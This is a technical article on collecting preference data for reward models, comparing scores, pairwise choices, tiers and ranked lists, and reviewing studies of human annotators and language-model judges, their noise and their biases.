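The instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs when training the reward model. They also trained it on the rankings rather than the 1-to-7 ratings, so it learned which outputs were better than others but not whether any of them was good.

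### Tiers with ties

A strict ranking forces annotators to order outputs they can't tell apart, and each forced choice then looks like a real preference in the data. Sorting outputs into tiers avoids this. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tiers in *EditReward-Bench*, a benchmark for testing reward models for image editing. Experts sorted five edited versions of an image into tiers for three qualities: how well the edit followed the instruction, whether it left the rest of the image alone, and overall quality.

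A result of 3|12|45 means image 3 is best, images 1 and 2 tie for second place, and images 4 and 5 tie for last. Of the ten pairs, eight have a winner and two are ties, which the researchers left out. The finished benchmark has 3,072 pairs.

In a trial, Luo and colleagues compared four experts who ranked sets of images alone with four pairs of experts who discussed each set and agreed on a ranking. On the strictest measure, discussion raised agreement from 82.9% to 95.0% on whether the rest of the image was left unchanged, and from 79.1% to 90.3% on overall quality. The researchers think a partner will notice small background distortions that one person easily misses. The pairs required twice as many people and usually took longer, and two experts who talk may settle on the more confident one's opinion.

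Five images can be ranked in tiers in 541 different ways, so these figures are very high if they refer to identical rankings, as the paper's definition implies. The researchers chose 11 editing models, including both weak and leading ones, to produce the images, so many differences in quality were probably obvious. They also report that a single team matched the majority view more than 97% of the time on average, but that majority included the team's own answer.

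The trial compared discussion with working alone, and everyone in it used tiers, so it doesn't show that tiers are better than a strict ranking. A project could test this by having some annotators sort outputs into tiers and others rank the same outputs without ties. If the annotators who rank strictly agree with each other only about half the time on pairs that the first group tied, the ties removed only guesses. If they agree much more often, annotators can see a difference that the tiers don't record.

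## What reward models can learn from scores, pairs and lists

A reward model learns only from the answers annotators record. A collection method is useful if it identifies the better output more often than other methods do, or if it records information about quality that they miss.

### How noise becomes wrong labels

Suppose an annotator's score for an output is the sum of three parts:

score = quality + leniency + error

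Leniency shifts all of an annotator's scores by the same amount, and varies between annotators with a standard deviation of *b*. Error varies from one judgement to the next, with a standard deviation of *e*. Two scores put a pair of outputs in the wrong order when leniency and error outweigh the true gap in quality. How often this happens depends on the variance of the difference between the scores.

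If different annotators score the two outputs, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2(*b*² + *e*²), because each score has its own leniency and error. If one annotator scores both on separate screens, the leniency cancels out and leaves 2*e*². If the annotator sees both on one screen, the errors may be correlated, for example because the annotator misunderstood the prompt. If that correlation is ρ, the variance is 2*e*²(1 − ρ).

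The table uses illustrative values for a five-point scale: a true gap of 0.5, *b* = 0.8, *e* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4. It assumes that leniency and error follow bell curves, and it ignores rounding to whole points.

| Who scores the two outputs | Variance of the difference | Worse output gets the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotators | 2.26 | 37% |
| One annotator, separate screens | 0.98 | 31% |
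| One annotator, one screen | 0.59 | 26% |

Slightly more than half of the improvement comes from having the same annotator score both outputs, as Riley and colleagues did on separate screens. Hiring more annotators instead is expensive. If three different people score each output, six in all, and the project averages their scores, the wrong output still gets the higher average 28% of the time, which is slightly worse than when one person scores both outputs on one screen.

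This model leaves out personal taste. An annotator who dislikes bullet points will mark down the same output on every screen, and only other annotators' ratings can correct for that. Showing outputs together may also shrink the differences that annotators report. If the gap of 0.5 shrank by a sixth, as the gap between systems did in the contrastive ESA experiment, the error rate on one screen would be 29%, eliminating most of the advantage over separate screens.

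### From choices to quality values

When annotators choose between outputs, developers need a formula that links the choices to quality. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed one in 1927. In his model, a person's impression of each item is its quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve, and the person chooses the item that makes the better impression. The probability of choosing A over B is

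P(A over B) = Φ((*q*ᴬ − *q*ᴮ) / *s*)

Here *q* is quality, *s* is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table's error rates come from this formula. For one annotator and separate screens, *s* is the square root of 0.98, or about 0.99, and Φ(0.5 / 0.99) is 0.69, so the chance of error is 31%.

The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, replaces the bell curve with a logistic one:

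P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

Here *e* is the constant, about 2.718, and *r* is the reward, the model's term for quality. A reward difference of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats Thurstone and Bradley–Terry as versions of one model that differ only in the curve. With suitable scaling, the two curves are never more than about one percentage point apart, so the choice between them rarely matters.

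Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one interpretation of the formula for human judges. They assume that each annotator has fixed biases for or against particular outputs and always makes the same choice on a given pair. The randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair, so a probability of 73% means that 73% of people prefer A. The same formula would also fit a single person who picks A 73% of the time, so a reward model can't distinguish differences in taste from inconsistency.

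Because rewards come from how often people agree, they measure differences in quality relative to the noise. In the illustration, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.8 when one annotator judges the outputs on separate screens and 1.1 when both are on the same screen. A small difference that nearly everyone notices can also produce a large reward difference. If 95% of annotators choose the answer with slightly neater headings, the model assigns a reward difference of about 3, the same as if 95% had chosen a correct answer over a wrong one. The distinction bias that Hsee and Zhang found in people who compare options could enter a reward model in this way.

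The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each output's chance of being picked is its weight, *e*^*r*, divided by the total weight of the outputs still available. Suppose the four answers about boiling an egg have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is

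4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.13

compared with 0.04 if the annotator ranked them at random. With two outputs, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. It assumes that the odds of A over B stay at 4 to 3 whatever else is on the screen, which decoys and near copies can violate.

### Why comparisons can't tell good from bad

If a developer adds a constant *c* to the reward of every output for a prompt, each weight in these formulas grows by the same factor, which then cancels out:

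*e*^(*r*ᴬ + *c*) / (*e*^(*r*ᴬ + *c*) + *e*^(*r*ᴮ + *c*)) = *e*^*r*ᴬ / (*e*^*r*ᴬ + *e*^*r*ᴮ)

Rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for the egg answers therefore predict the same choices and rankings as rewards of −8, −9, −11 and −12. The first set could mean that two answers are good and two are poor, and the second could mean that all four are dangerous. Comparing the four answers with each other can't show which set is right, however many comparisons are collected.

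Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this problem for InstructGPT by shifting all rewards before the final training step so that answers written by annotators had an average reward of 0. This sets one constant for the whole model, but the unknown constant can differ for every prompt. A neural network produces some overall reward level for each prompt because it uses the same parameters for all of them, but comparisons within a prompt can't show whether that level is right.

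Shah and colleagues describe the problem as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. We can work out quality values only if the lines connect all the points. Preference data usually form thousands of unconnected groups, one for each prompt. Arena's ranking of chatbots doesn't have this problem, because every model answers many prompts and is compared with many others. Sun and colleagues cite Arena data with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In typical reward model data, each output appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from outputs with similar text.

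The missing absolute level of reward doesn't matter when a reward model picks the best of several answers to one prompt. It also cancels out in some forms of reinforcement learning. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and measured each one's reward against the average of the other three, so adding a constant to all four rewards would have made no difference.

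Whether a reward model is trained on pairs or scores matters to a developer who wants to discard every answer below a certain standard. The best Bradley–Terry reward model from Wang and colleagues produced rewards between −33.5 and 2.7 on a standard test, and they warn that such a reward can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Their model trained on scores typically gave rewards between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. They recommend the score-trained model for filtering data.

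### Three ways to recover the level

Scores record the level of quality directly, but a rater's leniency doesn't cancel out as it does in comparisons. With the illustrative values, a single score is typically about 1.1 points away from the true quality (the square root of 0.8² + 0.7²). It is precise enough to tell a terrible answer from a good one, but not a 3 from a 3.5.

An "all bad" option is quicker. An annotator who uses it is in effect comparing each output with an imaginary one that is just good enough. If that imaginary output has the same reward for every prompt, rewards can be compared across prompts. Strict annotators will set it higher than lenient ones, so this option shares some of the problems of scores. It also helps only if the developer trains on the answers. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could choose "Neither response is valid", but Wang and colleagues removed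 those labels from the data. An ordinary tie can't replace this option because it could mean that both outputs are excellent or that both are terrible.

A project can also ask for comparisons across prompts. An annotator might see an answer about boiling an egg next to an answer about a river, and say which one serves its own prompt better. Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons also produce more accurate labels. A model's responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, so they are hard to rank. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, and people make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly when the gaps are small, and 84% when the typical gap is about three times as large.

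The researchers tested the idea on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with six small language models. For each model, they trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons and had them choose the best of 500 new responses. Those trained on cross-prompt comparisons chose better responses. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality, and it mostly disappeared when each pair consisted of the best and worst of ten. Randomly sampled pairs were about as close as pairs the researchers had deliberately made similar, which suggests that ordinary preference data could benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

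But the annotators were simulated by existing reward models, with random errors that depended only on the gap in reward. A person comparing responses to different prompts would have to understand both prompts at once and might favour the response to the more interesting question. Less of the person's error would also be shared between the two responses, so less would cancel out in the comparison. If the reward models had learned only from comparisons within prompts, the levels of their scores across prompts would also be arbitrary.

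Another drawback of pairs with large gaps is that their labels, though easy to get right, give little information about the size of the gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, this information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that one output is preferred to the other. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for evenly matched outputs and less than 0.05 when the reward difference is 3, so Sun and colleagues also advise comparing outputs that are fairly close in reward to estimate rewards accurately.

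A few comparisons between separate groups of items may not be enough to score all the items accurately. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, consider two groups with many comparisons inside each group and only one pair that connects them. For a fixed number of comparisons, their limit on the total error grows with the cube of the number of items, but only with the square when annotators compare every pair equally often. Sparse connections should affect a reward model less, because what it learns about one prompt partly carries over to others.

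### What a list is worth

A ranking of four outputs gives six pairs, but it contains less information than six independent choices because some pairs follow from others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Four outputs can be ranked in only 24 ways, while six independent choices have 64 possible outcomes.

The table measures this in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers, so a ranking of *k* outputs contains at most log₂(*k*!) bits.

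| Outputs in the ranking | Pairs | Most information | Bits per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 0.76 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits | 0.51 |

Ranking a list can still give more information per output read than comparing separate pairs. Three separate pairs require the annotator to read six outputs and give at most three bits, or half a bit per output. A ranking of four outputs gives up to 1.15 bits per output, and the annotator reads the prompt only once. These are upper limits for people who rank without error. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites a recommendation to have people compare no more than seven options.

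The pairs from one list also share errors. A hundred rankings of nine outputs yield 3,600 pairs from only 900 outputs and 100 prompts. A researcher who treats the pairs as independent will overestimate how precise the results are.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they trained InstructGPT's reward model. They first shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. In a ranking of nine, each output appears in eight pairs, so a single pass through the data adjusted the model up to eight times on the same text. Their reward models tended to overfit after seeing the data once, meaning they began to memorise the training examples and got worse at judging new ones. With shuffled pairs, they overfit within the first pass.

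They solved it by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, in a single adjustment. The loss for a prompt, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −[2 / (*k*(*k* − 1))] × Σ log P(*y*ʷ over *y*ˡ)

The sum covers every pair in the ranking, *y*ʷ is the output the annotator ranked higher, *y*ˡ is the one ranked lower, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability. If the reward model scores the higher-ranked output 2 points above the other, the pair adds 0.13 to the sum of losses. If it scores the lower-ranked output 2 points above the other, the pair adds 2.13. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Otherwise, a ranking of nine outputs would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

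The grouped loss stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on new data. It also saved computing time because the model processed each output only once. In a separate test, the finished reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. That is close to the 72.6% rate at which annotators agreed with each other.

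This loss still treats a ranking as a set of pairs. Zhu and colleagues compared it with a loss based on the Plackett–Luce probability of the whole ranking. They proved that both methods find the true rewards given enough data, if annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. With large samples, the whole-ranking method has less random error. In simulations with up to 500 rankings, it was more accurate for lists of four, and its advantage was larger for lists of nine.

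The advantage may not hold for real annotators. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, and the rewards depended on only three known features of each output. For small samples, Zhu and colleagues proved a better guarantee for separate pairs, although they think this comes from a weakness in their proof.

A better formula also can't make up for outputs that annotators rarely see. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a system that picks the response with the highest estimated reward still chooses poorly on average, however many comparisons it has. Some responses appear so rarely in the data that their estimated rewards can be far too high by chance. The remedy is to lower the estimated rewards of responses with little evidence. Ouyang and colleagues do something similar by penalising the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

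### When comparing beats scoring

Scores seem to contain more information than choices, since two scores can be turned into a choice but not the reverse. This argument depends on people scoring both items in their heads before comparing them. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2014 in seven experiments, each with 100 online workers. Each worker either gave a number for every item or chose the item with the higher number in each pair. The researchers then turned the numbers into choices.

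| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
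| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers made fewer errors and finished sooner in all seven tasks when they compared items. For taglines and search results, which have no right answers, an "error" is a disagreement between workers. These two tasks are the most like judging chatbot answers, and their error rates differed only slightly, by two and five percentage points.

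Choices produce fewer errors than scores, but that doesn't always make up for the detail they lose. For three tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated each item's value, using Thurstone's model for the choices. They stretched both sets of estimates to the range of the true values, which also supplied the top and bottom of the scale that choices alone can't provide. For distances, choices gave about half the squared error of scores (0.17 versus 0.33). For spelling mistakes, the two were about equal (0.36 versus 0.35), even though the choices put the paragraphs in a better order.

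In their theory, the error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as the number of answers grows, so the better method depends on how noisy a single answer is, not on the number of items or answers. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known values and using comparisons if their noise is low enough. The theory doesn't give an exact threshold for that noise, because its upper and lower limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

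In the illustrative noise model, suppose people choose between outputs using the same noisy impressions they would use to score them. For two outputs of nearly equal quality, a choice then contains about 64% as much information about the gap as the difference between two unrounded scores with the same noise. With the values used earlier, a choice on one screen is about as informative as two scores from one annotator on separate screens, and more than twice as informative as two scores from different annotators. Two scores given on one screen are the most informative, which is a reason to ask for joint ratings when the time they take is acceptable.

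### Reward models trained on both kinds of answer

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, studied scores and choices from their collection to their use in training a translation system. They took 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the translations in each pair and could state no preference.

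Students agreed with each other about as much on ratings (alpha of 0.23) as on choices (0.24). Standardising each student's ratings raised the alpha for ratings to 0.28. Students repeated their own choices somewhat more consistently than their ratings (0.51 versus 0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later reported agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices. Those figures cover only the most consistent students, eight of the 16 raters and five of the 14 choosers, so they are weak evidence that ratings are more reliable.

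The researchers trained one reward model to predict the standardised ratings and another to predict the choices, using a Bradley–Terry model. The correlation between predicted reward and the number of edits needed to turn a translation into a human reference was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on choices, where more negative is better. They then used each reward model to train the translation system and measured its overlap with reference translations on a 100-point scale called BLEU. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on choices.

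The better result seems more likely to come from the extra detail in scores, or from the way Kreutzer and colleagues trained on choices, than from the reliability of the ratings. They connect it to reliability, but the gap between the two methods stayed as large when they replaced the students with a program that scored translations consistently. In that experiment, the correlations were −0.26 for scores and −0.13 for choices, and the final BLEU scores were 28.2 and 27.8. Both reward models also drew about four-fifths of their training examples from automatically scored translations, which makes it harder to tell how much the students' answers contributed.

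Learning from scores doesn't always work well, however. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles from users of a shopping site. Learning from those ratings gave disappointing results, probably because the ratings were too unreliable.

When labels are noisy, developers may also do better by training ordinary classifiers on the pairs instead of a Bradley–Terry model. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an output had won or lost its comparison from that output alone. In their simulations, Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers did better when more were. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their disagreements came from independent errors, each annotator would be wrong about 16% of the time, a rate at which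 the classifiers did better. But much of this disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than errors, and the simulations didn't include such differences.

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a closer comparison because the same annotators gave both scores and choices. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two responses a higher reward.

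| Trained on | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The weighted version counts a pair marked "better" twice as much as one marked "slightly better", and a pair marked "much better" three times as much. With weighting, choices did about as well as scores, since the 0.3-point difference is well within the sampling error of roughly half a point for each figure. Training on scores first and then on choices gave the best result, and Wang and colleagues think this is because scores and choices each contain some information that the other lacks. That gain of 0.7 points is also small for a test of this size.

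RewardBench only tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, so it gives no credit for detecting when both are bad, which is the main information that scores add. It also measures success with comparisons, and that kind of evaluation favoured training on choices in the best-of-64 test by Bansal and colleagues.

The HelpSteer2-Preference scores are joint ratings, so the near tie between scores and choices is evidence only about the effect of the question annotators answer. A reward model trained on isolated ratings of the same responses might do worse. To measure the effect of the display, a developer could collect a second set of scores by showing annotators one response at a time, train a third reward model on them, and test all three models with both kinds of human judgement.

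## When a language model does the rating

Much preference data now comes from language models used as judges. According to Lambert, researchers turned to them because human preference data was expensive. A judge reads a prompt with instructions and one or more outputs, then writes a score, a choice or a ranking. If the developer starts a new conversation for each output, the judge has no memory of earlier ones, so it can't grow stricter during a session or mark an output down because the last one was excellent, as people do. But anything in the prompt can still affect the score, including other outputs and the order of the points on the scale.

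### Scores for one output

A language model judge can be inconsistent even when it has no memory of its earlier ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated responses one at a time, ten times each. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. On a scale from 1 to 10, responses known to be preferred often scored above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower.

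AI judges also differ from one another in how they use a scale, as the translation annotators at WMT did. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four open models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, while the two Qwen3 judges mostly gave scores near 10.

The order of the score descriptions matters even when a judge sees only one output. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that a judge choosing from a list of described scores is answering a multiple-choice question. They rotated the five descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would therefore pick each position 20% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position in up to 28% of cases, and Gemma-3-27B picked the last in up to 31%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed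 close to 20%.

Reordering the descriptions changed which response scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, although many of these responses were probably close in quality. Averaging over several random orders reduces the problem. For judges that benefited, using three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two-thirds as much as using ten.

### Whether comparison rewards style

GPT-3.5's scores and choices conflicted about as often as people's did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but that doesn't show whether the scores or the choices were better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether style misleads judges more when they compare responses than when they rate them one at a time. They recorded which response each judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Then they had another model rewrite the losing response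 to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts.

The judges were small and large versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when they compared the two responses directly, and about 9% of the time when they scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. The large judges did no better than the small ones overall. The other comparison prompts, which told judges to be objective and ignore length, didn't prevent similar biases.

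A judge that gives every response a 5 would never switch, so a low switching rate isn't necessarily good. A second test addressed this problem by using prompts with formatting rules that software can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both responses obeyed the rules and differed only in style, judges gave them the same isolated score in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties. The researchers then rewrote responses that broke some of the rules to make them more assertive. The two large judges became much less accurate at comparing these with responses that obeyed all the rules, especially when only one or two rules were broken, but their isolated scores were about as accurate as before.

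The 35% figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote answers from older models such as LLaMA-13B and may have improved some of them despite its instructions. People might also have switched to some of the rewritten answers.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, measured how often judges picked the output labelled as better in 319 tricky pairs of outputs and 358 ordinary pairs of chatbot responses. In each tricky pair, one output follows the instruction and the other looks appealing but doesn't. The table shows the percentage for each judge.

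| Judge | Tricky pairs, scored alone | Tricky pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 36 | 76 | 88 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 89 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 68 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 90 | 94 |

Isolated scoring did better than comparison on the tricky pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. With GPT-4o, the difference on the tricky pairs was only six pairs, which could be chance. By these figures, isolated scoring with GPT-3.5 would be more accurate overall if at least 43% of a project's pairs were tricky. With GPT-4o, the share would have to be about two-thirds.

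Judges often seem to identify the right fault but choose the faulty output anyway. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations for wrong choices on tricky pairs, and 64 correctly described a weakness in the output that the judge went on to choose. In one comparison, the instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One output described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed many uses of AI in medicine, finance and elsewhere. GPT-3.5 chose the list because it was broader. People made a similar mistake in Bansal's "peeling" example.

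Jeong and colleagues then had judges write an assessment of each output separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on tricky pairs from 36% to 54%, but GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly. Hsee and Zhang give people similar advice.

Newer judges still show part of this trade-off. In *PersEvalBench*, comparison found more of the better responses but also produced more outright errors.

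### Scoring with another output in view

Both older studies changed the question along with the display. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the display, because its judge scored each response from 0 to 9 whether it saw one response or two. Its "pairwise" prompts therefore produce joint ratings.

He and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, with one prompt for isolated scoring and five for joint scoring, some of which added guidelines, explanations or a checklist for the task. They turned each set of scores into preference pairs and trained the same eight-billion-parameter model directly on them. The model trained on isolated scores averaged 43.5 out of 100 over five benchmarks, up from 34.0 before this training. The models trained on joint scores averaged between 40.3 and 41.8, and the checklist prompt produced the lowest score.

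Isolated scoring beat the best joint prompt by 1.7 points in the main experiment, by 1.5 when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct replaced the original judge, and by 0.7 with a different set of instructions. It also led on ArenaHard, a benchmark on which another AI judge compares answers in pairs, so the advantage doesn't come only from training and testing with the same format.

The better results don't necessarily mean that the isolated scores were more accurate. He and colleagues also averaged five isolated scores per response, which should reduce random error, but the resulting model did 1.9 points worse than one trained on single scores, a difference as large as the effect of the display. This may be because averaging creates fractional scores, which turn near ties into training pairs. They separately found that pairs two or three points apart made better training data than pairs with smaller or larger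 gaps. Joint scoring, which they averaged over both orders, may have changed the gaps in the same way. Comparing the scores with human judgements, or rerunning the experiment with the same gaps in every condition, would help to show whether accuracy explains the better results.

Seeing other outputs can help a judge score more accurately if it has been trained to use them. In *COMET-poly*, Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) retrained COMET, a small model that predicts human scores for translations, to also read a second translation of the same source. The correlation with human scores on WMT's 2024 data rose from 0.105 to 0.160. Scoring both translations together raised it slightly further, to 0.167, and took about 20% less computing time per score. Gains began to level off after two additional translations.

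The second translation helped most when the one being scored was poor, and the second one's quality made little difference. Scoring improved most when the translation being scored had a wrong number, copied the source text or was a refusal to translate, and the second translation didn't have the same fault. As in the Severn example, the conflict between the two outputs revealed the mistake.

Züfle and colleagues found no such benefit when they prompted a general language model of 70 billion parameters without retraining it. Its correlation was 0.266 when it rated a translation alone and 0.245 when the prompt also included a similar translation. COMET had learned how to use a neighbouring translation from about 600,000 human scores, while the larger model had only the instructions in its prompt.

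A more recent experiment shows that seeing other replies can shift different judges' ratings in opposite directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer from 1 to 5, both with and without seeing replies from six invented people. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when all six replies were correct and lower ratings when all six were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two smaller models did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

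The reverse pattern looks like a contrast effect, but it could also arise because the replies affect whether the answer seems true. Correct replies can reveal a mistake in the answer, while six people repeating a false claim may make the same claim in the answer look true. The study's measure doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the replies, so it can't separate these explanations. The four open judges also rated answers known to be right or wrong. The average gap between right and wrong answers was 1.6 points when the judges couldn't see the correct answer and 3.3 points when they could. So a reference answer gives a judge information it would otherwise have to get from neighbouring outputs, which may be wrong.

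### Lists and the order of the outputs

Ranking outputs in a list is attractive because it needs fewer calls to the judge. Comparing seven outputs in every possible pair, in both orders, takes 42 calls. Scoring them separately takes seven, and ranking them together takes one call for each order tried.

When a language model judges several outputs together, its preference between two of them can depend on the others, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by showing responses A and B to Llama 3 judges along with a third response, then replacing only the third. The 70-billion-parameter judge reversed its order of A and B in 7.1% of cases when the third response came last and in 13.5% when it came first. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 10.5% and 17%.

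An output's position in the list can also affect how the model ranks it, though the effect was small in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). The AI judge there ranked lists of five responses. It ranked a response first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on the response's position, close to the 20% expected without any bias.

Order can strongly affect a judge's choices even when the judge picks each position about equally often. A judge could favour the first response on half of the prompts and the last on the other half, and the two biases would partly cancel out in the totals. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) therefore gave language models the same recommendation lists in different orders and compared the rankings. It found that how evenly a model treats positions overall can be a poor guide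 to whether its rankings stay the same when the order changes. To find out how much order affects a judge, a developer has to rerun the same lists in different orders.

Developers can also show the model the candidates in several orders and combine the resulting rankings, as *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes for search results. *RankBuffer* (2026), which uses rankings as training rewards, randomises the order of the candidates. A single random order still leaves errors in individual rankings, as it does with human annotators.

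There is little evidence comparing all three displays with current models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had AI judges either pick the best of four responses shown together or score each one separately from 1 to 10. The separate scores often tied. The paper reported whichever method gave each judge the better result, so the published scores don't show which method works better in general.

Some developers now collect scores and choices together. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), built from Google's Gemma 4, scores two responses and ranks one above the other. Its training data include every pair in both orders, and training penalises the judge when its scores and ranking conflict. This makes its scores and rankings more consistent, but because the judge is trained to make them agree, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

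### Checking an AI judge against people

Developers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, so the result depends on how people were allowed to answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which more than one answer is reasonable. For example, a person and a judge might both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are fair descriptions of the same output. If they must choose one, the person may choose "not toxic" and the judge "toxic", which counts as a disagreement. If they could tick every reasonable answer, they would both tick both and agree completely.

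Guerdan and colleagues compared forced choices with sets of acceptable answers on 11 rating tasks, using eight commercial models from 2025 or earlier as judges. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small ranked seventh when they compared the judges with people's forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when they used sets of acceptable answers. Claude's decisions about which outputs to filter were then 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

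These reversals are hypothetical because the judges gave both kinds of answer, but the human data contained only forced choices. The researchers had to assume what share of people who said "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and they tried a range of values based on the judges' answers. When that share was below about 20% to 30%, one measure based on the full spread of forced choices selected judges almost as well as the sets did.

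The same problem affects comparisons between displays. Jeong and colleagues also tested judges on 1,131 human judgements of pairs from MT-Bench, in which people could prefer either response or call a tie. GPT-4o matched 69% of these judgements when it compared the responses and 52% when it scored them one at a time. A judge that compares responses may match people's choices partly because it overweights the same small differences they do. The tricky pairs are less affected, because one output clearly fails to follow the instruction. Having people score the MT-Bench responses one at a time would show how much of comparison's advantage depends on the labels.

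Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving people a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option where possible. For existing forced-choice data, they suggest asking people for both kinds of answer on a small sample. In their simulations, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as good as those chosen with complete data.
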